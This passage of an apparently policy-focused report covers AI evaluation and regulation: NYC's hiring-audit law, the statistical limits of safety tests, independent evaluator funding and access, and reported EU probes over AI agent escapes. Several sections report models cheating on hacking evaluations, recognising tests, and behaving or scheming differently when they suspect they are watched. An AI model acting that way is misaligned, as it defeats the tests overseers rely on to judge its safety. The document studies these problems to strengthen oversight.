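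The Commission may soon have to choose an interpretation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

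## New York City's hiring law: a precise test that few employers reported

New York City put a formula for measuring bias into its own rules, whereas the EU left how to measure it to standards bodies. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly audit of certain hiring tools for racial and sex bias and to publish a summary. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An auditor with the right data can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Yet few employers have published an audit, and outsiders cannot tell how many were required to.

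### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. To be covered, a tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

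Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer makes decisions as well as on the software. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring résumés. One gives the score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't, although a low score could hurt an applicant almost as much. A manager who reads the score first and then considers everything else may not know whether she gives the score more weight than any other factor, and so whether her company needs an audit.

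An employer with a covered tool must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer must also post a summary of the results in the careers section of its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it is one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for each tool.

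### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied to get the group's selection rate. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 40 of 200 from another, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the second group's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The auditor does this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

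The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, and DCWP attaches no consequence to that result.

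The only widely used benchmark is the federal 80% guideline, or four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. To reach 0.8 in the example above, the tool would have to select 48 people from the second group instead of 40. The guideline is a rule of thumb, so an employer can lose a discrimination case even with a ratio above 0.8, and may defend a lower ratio by showing that its tool is job-related.

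Together, the city law and the federal guideline give employers a reason not to report. The city doesn't punish employers for a low ratio, but it makes them publish a number that a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer could use against them. An employer may decide that a city fine for not publishing the number would cost less than a discrimination suit.

### Why silence proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

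An employer with no posted report may not have been breaking the law, so the figures do not show that about 95% of employers were. An employer might not use hiring software at all, or might give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. Some employers may not have known about the law or may still have been looking for an auditor, and others may have posted the report where nobody could find it. An employer could also lawfully send its notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

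The students' findings don't show how many employers the law covered, so the share of covered employers that had published a report could be low or high. If the law covered all 267 employers that were hiring in the city, the share was 5%. If it covered only 20, the share was 70%.

The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice complies with the law, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who do the screening instead are less biased than the software.

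Employers may also be withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that any particular employer hid a result. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

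### What the published audits measured

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), analysed 44 reports covering 116 audits that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

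At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier study counted individual ratios instead, and found that nine of 386 were low. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If low ratios were as rare as the earlier study found and occurred at random, about 42% of full audits would still contain at least one.

The more serious problem was that 83% of the audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, while another 40 applicants do not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.83. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.69. If the tool selected all 40, women would have the higher selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios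 could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The rule allows this when an employer has too little history for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the actual tool is.

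Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide how any one company uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results in reports from different employers, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

The formula for tools that score candidates can also miss disparities among the top scorers. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

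Auditors disagreed even about the simple division. The auditor divides by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose the tool selects 40% of a very small group, 30% of a large one and 27% of another. The last group's ratio is 0.68 if the auditor compares it with the small group, but 0.90 if the auditor excludes the small group and compares it with the large one.

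### How the city checked the reports

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though not necessarily at 17 companies. The problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample.

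The two reviewers' very different verdicts on the same documents are more likely due to a lack of skill or care at DCWP than to vague wording in the law, because DCWP staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But DCWP declined to investigate all 17 potential problems fully, so it is unclear how many were real violations.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so DCWP's review covered only employers that had already reported something. To find the others, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. When auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

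The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate without a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to do so. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office. But it would not set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

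### Which failures technical knowledge could have prevented

DCWP had access to technical knowledge that could have improved the metric. Auditing firms, software vendors and academics commented on the draft rules in January 2023, according to the page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. One auditing firm, Holistic AI, warned about small samples and about score distributions for which the formula could give misleading results. The final rule kept the median but lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which reduces the influence of chance. This exclusion can also leave results for small groups unreported. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

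Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a covered tool. Ignorance of AI had little to do with the unclear scope. Even drafters who fully understood machine learning would have had to decide how much influence a score may have before the law applies. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would be clearer, but it would cover more employers and raise the total cost.

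Employers can also choose whether to report, and even a clear definition does little if nobody checks whose tools meet it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. The city could go further and require each employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it considers any of them exempt. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law. Designing such a register takes administrative experience more than knowledge of AI.

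The weak reviews at DCWP involved a lack of technical skill in enforcing the law. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, better drafting would not have fixed this.

The case therefore gives limited support to the claim that rules without technical grounding are vague or onerous. The law's most technical part, the impact ratio, was also its clearest, although auditors still disagreed about edge cases. The vaguest part concerned how people make decisions. In Diver's terms, the impact ratio was easy to apply but poorly matched to its purpose.

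It is harder to say whether the law was onerous. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, and that waiting ten business days would prolong staff shortages. The final rule kept the wait but lets employers post the notice on their careers page, so a permanent notice might avoid repeated delays. Still, if the law prevents no discrimination, even a modest burden is out of proportion. Wright and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too incomplete to show whether the law has reduced discrimination, but they credit it with making some employers examine their tools.

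### What changed in 2026

DCWP is now better equipped to enforce the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has a new Research and Analytics Division and that algorithmic decision-making was an early priority. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes could improve the agency's reviews and lead it to look for employers that have not reported, but they would not by themselves settle which tools the law covers.

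In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the parts of the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. It plans for the change to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explains that applicants could still sue, because that right comes from the Civil Rights Act. New York State also wrote this kind of claim into its own human rights law in December 2025. Employers may therefore lose a familiar threshold, but publishing a low ratio remains legally risky.

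Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Illinois employers cannot comply merely by publishing a ratio, but they have less guidance than New York City employers on how to measure the effect.

Another federal change could make New York City's formula less precise. DCWP's rule uses the race and sex categories that employers must report on a federal form, the EEO-1. On 9 November the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish the form, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). If the form is abolished, employers could argue that those categories no longer exist. The city could prevent this dispute by listing the categories in its own rule.

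## Whether today's evaluations can carry legal weight

New York City does not penalize employers for a low impact ratio, so they have had little reason to dispute the arithmetic in court. A developer that had to cancel a product launch because of a test score would have a strong reason to challenge the test. Its lawyers would ask how often the test gives a wrong answer and whether a result from a test environment applies to real users.

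### What a court would ask

US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by four factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. *AI Takes the Stand* lists them as whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Software that matches DNA samples has passed, because experts could compare its output with that of rival programs and calculate error rates.

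Most of these cases concern software-generated evidence, but lawyers could raise the same questions about tests of AI models. A test for whether a model helps people build weapons would hold up worse than the DNA software, because evaluators would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous to measure how often the test clears a dangerous one. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether experts should test an AI system's algorithm, its training data or the whole system. It predicts that courts will decide one application at a time rather than through a single landmark case.

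Courts do not demand perfect evidence. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025) points to a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, *Bazemore v. Friday*, under which flaws in an otherwise sound statistical analysis affect its weight but do not keep it out of court. Judges reviewing a regulator's decision are usually more lenient still, asking mainly whether the regulator acted reasonably on the evidence it had. A regulator could therefore probably get a court to consider a test score, but would have more trouble showing what the score proves, especially if the developer holds most of the data. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes lawsuits in which one side relied on the developer's own validation studies and its opponents struggled to get enough access to run independent tests.

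### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A model that breaks into a practice network while testers watch has some hacking skill, at least under those conditions, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, however closely evaluators examine the attempt. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested sometimes cheated on hacking tasks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking how the model reached its answer.

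Tests of how often a model misbehaves have a similar limit. Suppose testers send a model 300 requests for help with fraud, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent trials without a failure.

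At a million uses a day, even a 1% failure rate means about 10,000 daily failures. To bring the upper bound on failures down to ten a day, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

Even the 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 requests and sent each one ten times, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials, and the bound would be closer to 10%. Or suppose the model never fails on English requests but fails on 40% of requests in other languages, which make up 5% of real use. If all the test requests were in English, the testers would never see a failure, however many trials they ran. The real failure rate would be 2%, twice the bound, or 20,000 failures a day.

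OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the frequency of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

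The method still made large errors. For one behaviour, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. It is also poor at finding rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but at a million real conversations a day it would happen about every ten days. Outsiders would find the method harder to use because only developers hold recent private conversations. With an older public collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

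### Assumptions to declare and justify

A developer that uses test results to argue that its model is safe also relies on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that the law should require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. It lists three assumptions for existing models and seven for models not yet trained. Developers try to anticipate the dangers of future models by testing current models for precursor skills, which are expected to appear before the dangerous skills do.

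| Subject | Assumption about an existing model | Assumption about a future model |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Testers have also considered the ways open to a more capable model |
| Stand-in tasks | A model that fails the harmless task would fail the dangerous one | The tasks are a good measure of the precursor skills |
| Elicitation | Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Testers have fully drawn out the precursor skills |
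| Order | | A model cannot gain the dangerous skill without the precursor |
| Gap | | Enough extra training separates the two for testers to notice the first in time |
| Inputs | | Testers track everything that makes models more capable |
| Forecasts | | Testers can turn this information into accurate predictions |

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Evaluators can consult weapons experts, and they have an advantage over most criminals because they can test a version of the model without its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify all three assumptions for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model could find a route to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

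They propose that development stop if tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe developers cannot justify many of these assumptions today, so the rule could halt much of the work on advanced AI. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has called for such a halt. A legislature could require developers to declare their assumptions without requiring development to stop. For example, if a developer had to state its assumption that any model unable to break into its practice network would also fail against a real one, critics could look for a counterexample.

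### How sound the tests are

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, mostly from leading academic conferences, and found a weakness in nearly every paper. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not focus on tests by government institutes or companies, so those tests may be better or worse.

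A missing uncertainty estimate would give a developer's lawyers an easy argument. Suppose the law sets a pass mark of 80% and a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so the model's true accuracy may be below the pass mark. If it answered 830 of 1,000 correctly, the interval would run from about 81% to 85%, and the pass would be much harder to dispute.

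Adding questions to a test does not help if they measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of the same skill should rise and fall together, and they should be distinguishable from scores for other skills. If a law limited hacking skill, for example, models that do well on one hacking test should also do well on another. If the scores merely followed the models' general ability, the law would in effect restrict the most capable models, whether or not they were unusually good at hacking.

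### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify records of both. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

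A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one, but some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a quick experiment that its author, peralice, calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed.

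OpenAI found the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models respected warnings, but some models seemed to respond as if it measured something else. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

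A regulator therefore cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the score may be too high or too low. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims remain reliable when a model recognizes tests. A finding that a model *can* do something still holds for the conditions of the test. A finding about how often it does so becomes less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below a legal limit may be false. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it does not suspect a test, the real rate is 25%.

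Repeating the same test would not reveal the problem, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same tasks in conditions that resemble ordinary use and comparing the results. A developer that decided alone what ordinary use looks like could choose conditions in which its model does well. The researchers want independent auditors to take part in the decision and outsiders to be able to challenge it.

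Even if a model never mentions being tested, evaluators also cannot assume that it is unaware of the test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than the company's researchers believe.

### Goodhart's law and the measurement trap

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to AI oversight. They argue that developers compete on published tests and train their models to do well on them, so scores can rise without the models becoming safer.

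The main example is Volkswagen. In 2015 US regulators learned that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the scheme by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so a law that punished only deliberate cheating by companies would not cover such a case.

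Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because a single combined score can hide a decline in one area behind an improvement in another. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates between groups, and stable performance with new kinds of applicants. They also want independent reviewers to check periodically whether each test still measures what it should. Warning signs include a sudden jump in scores and higher scores without better results in real use. They also recommend sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless reviewers validate it again. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned review of this kind, a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

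These remedies would make evaluation more reliable but could make the law harder to apply. If a model passes three measures and fails a fourth, two evaluators could disagree about whether it complies, unless the law defines compliance for mixed results in advance. A sunset clause could leave a regulator with no valid test if reviewers run late, as Europe's standards bodies did. To avoid this gap, a legislature could let a poor result on an expired test trigger an investigation, but bar developers from using a good result to support a release.

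Gasser and colleagues also prefer rules that set who reviews a system and what counts as evidence of harm over rules that set fixed numerical targets. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) shows how this approach can go wrong. New York's court system has repeatedly called for error rates and independent tests of legal AI tools. Because that evidence does not exist, the court system relies on training, checklists and approval procedures, which cannot show whether the tools work.

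### The case for using imperfect tests

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, replies that policymakers who ignore flawed tests usually end up deciding without evidence. He wants evaluators to publish exactly what they tested and how, and governments or companies to decide how they will use the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about safety. He works for an evaluator, but some sceptics partly agree. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research doubts that results are very informative outside the tested settings, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models which cheat on tasks are not pursuing a long-term goal.

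Tests can also help developers fix problems. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had seen. By the company's own account, improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests that a test can be useful even when its score does not match the real failure rate.

Regulators in other fields accept imperfect tests and add other checks. If none of the 3,000 people in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators may approve the drug if its benefits justify the risk, and then monitor reports from doctors and patients. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU kept laboratory emissions tests and added tests on the road.

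Both comparisons favour monitoring after release, although a regulator can withdraw a drug more easily than a model that people have already downloaded. Neither comparison shows that AI tests are as reliable as drug trials. A patient's liver does not react differently because the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make evaluations less useful. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

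### Which legal uses the evidence supports

The evidence a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends deciding before testing, where possible, what evidence will be required. If the results have several credible explanations, the assessor should ask whether each would justify the same action.

In the invented weapons study from earlier, 20 of 100 volunteers succeeded without the model and 30 of 100 succeeded with it, an uplift of ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that uplift runs from about −2 to 22 points. If the law allows an uplift of up to five points, the low end of the interval means the model gives no help, and the high end is far over the limit. Further testing makes sense in either case, but a long ban makes sense only if the uplift is over the limit. With 1,000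 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points, and the regulator would have good grounds to block the release.

Current tests can support a duty to disclose, since a developer can report its methods and results without anyone treating them as proof of safety. They can also trigger closer scrutiny. A false alarm would mean some weeks of extra testing for the developer, which is a modest burden if the suspected harm is severe.

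Blocking a release requires stronger evidence, but some tests can provide it. The case for a block is strongest when a model has repeatedly shown a dangerous skill in tests that ruled out cheating and used a threshold set in advance. Apollo Research described a mature field of evaluation as one in which everyone knows beforehand what follows from a result. Evaluation has not yet reached that point, so the law would have to specify the consequences itself. The block should be provisional, and the developer should be able to challenge the test or add safeguards and try again.

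A passing score cannot carry the same legal weight because it does not show that a model is safe, especially when outside testers have had only days to examine it. It should therefore not exempt a developer from liability or from monitoring after release. Current tests also cannot reliably show that a model misbehaves less often in real use than a legal limit allows. OpenAI's models did worse in the test than in real work, so enforcing such a limit through tests could also block a model that would have complied in real use.

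Regulators could still use estimates of these rates by requiring developers to publish a forecast before release and the measured rate afterwards. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers share both. Over several releases, officials would learn which tests predict real behaviour well enough to justify a stricter rule. At first, regulators should penalise developers only for failing to publish, because a developer fined for every underestimate would inflate its forecasts.

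## How payment, access and legal duty change what evaluators report

A sound test is of little use to a regulator if the evaluator leaves out the worst results or has no time to look for them. Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for things like a fee, a copy of an unreleased model, or permission to publish their findings. Some of the best evidence on how such dependence affects reports comes from factories in western India.

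### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who measures air and water pollution over three visits and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

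Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system. The researchers ran the trial with the regulator at 473 factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

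| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Surprise checks on the auditor | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

For the surprise checks, or back-checks, staff from engineering colleges visited the factory after the auditor, typically within about ten days, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

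The researchers also ran back-checks at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, when the true share was 59%. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. They removed between half and 70% of the average understatement, so auditors' readings were still too low on average.

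Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules. The false reports therefore seem to have come mainly from the incentives, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would not have been enough.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

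Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed, but they explain why each might fail alone. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the checks. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them, whoever assigned the job. A legislature that copied only the central fund would be adopting a measure the trial did not test on its own.

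### Who pays AI evaluators

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, since the agencies may have differed in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

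Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, fears that AI audits will repeat a mistake made in bond rating. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalls that bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators.

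Two prominent AI evaluators handle payment differently. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover its costs. SecureBio says it discloses this funding in its public reports and never accepts money that depends on the results.

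A fee that does not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but the client can still hire someone else next time. Gujarat's new rules also removed that threat, because a factory could not replace an auditor it disliked.

An evaluator may also want other work from the same client. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, under which it promotes the use of Anthropic's AI by companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and overlooked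 signs of fraud. Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a finding, but an evaluator in its position could lose other business with the client as well as the evaluation fee.

### Four days with a new model

An evaluator that accepts no money still needs access to the model. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but received only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. The disclosure also cites AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, under which testers often need at least 20 business days.

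The lost time limits what a tester can find. If SecureBio's staff could check 100 of a model's answers a day by hand (an invented figure), they would check 400 in four days and 2,000 in 20. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be 0.75% after four days and 0.15% after 20. Some tests, including the AI Security Institute's automated ones, take longer than four days.

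SecureBio's case does not seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the problem to get worse.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups its requirements under five headings:

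- *Access and resources.* SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters, since users might find a way around the filters. If its access was too limited to judge the model properly, its public report says so.
- *Conflicts of interest.* It discloses who paid, along with any other ties that bear on the assessment.
- *Analytic autonomy.* It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
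- *Transparency.* It publishes which tests it ran, the settings it used and how long it had the model.
- *Sensitive information.* Developers can ask it to remove trade secrets but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

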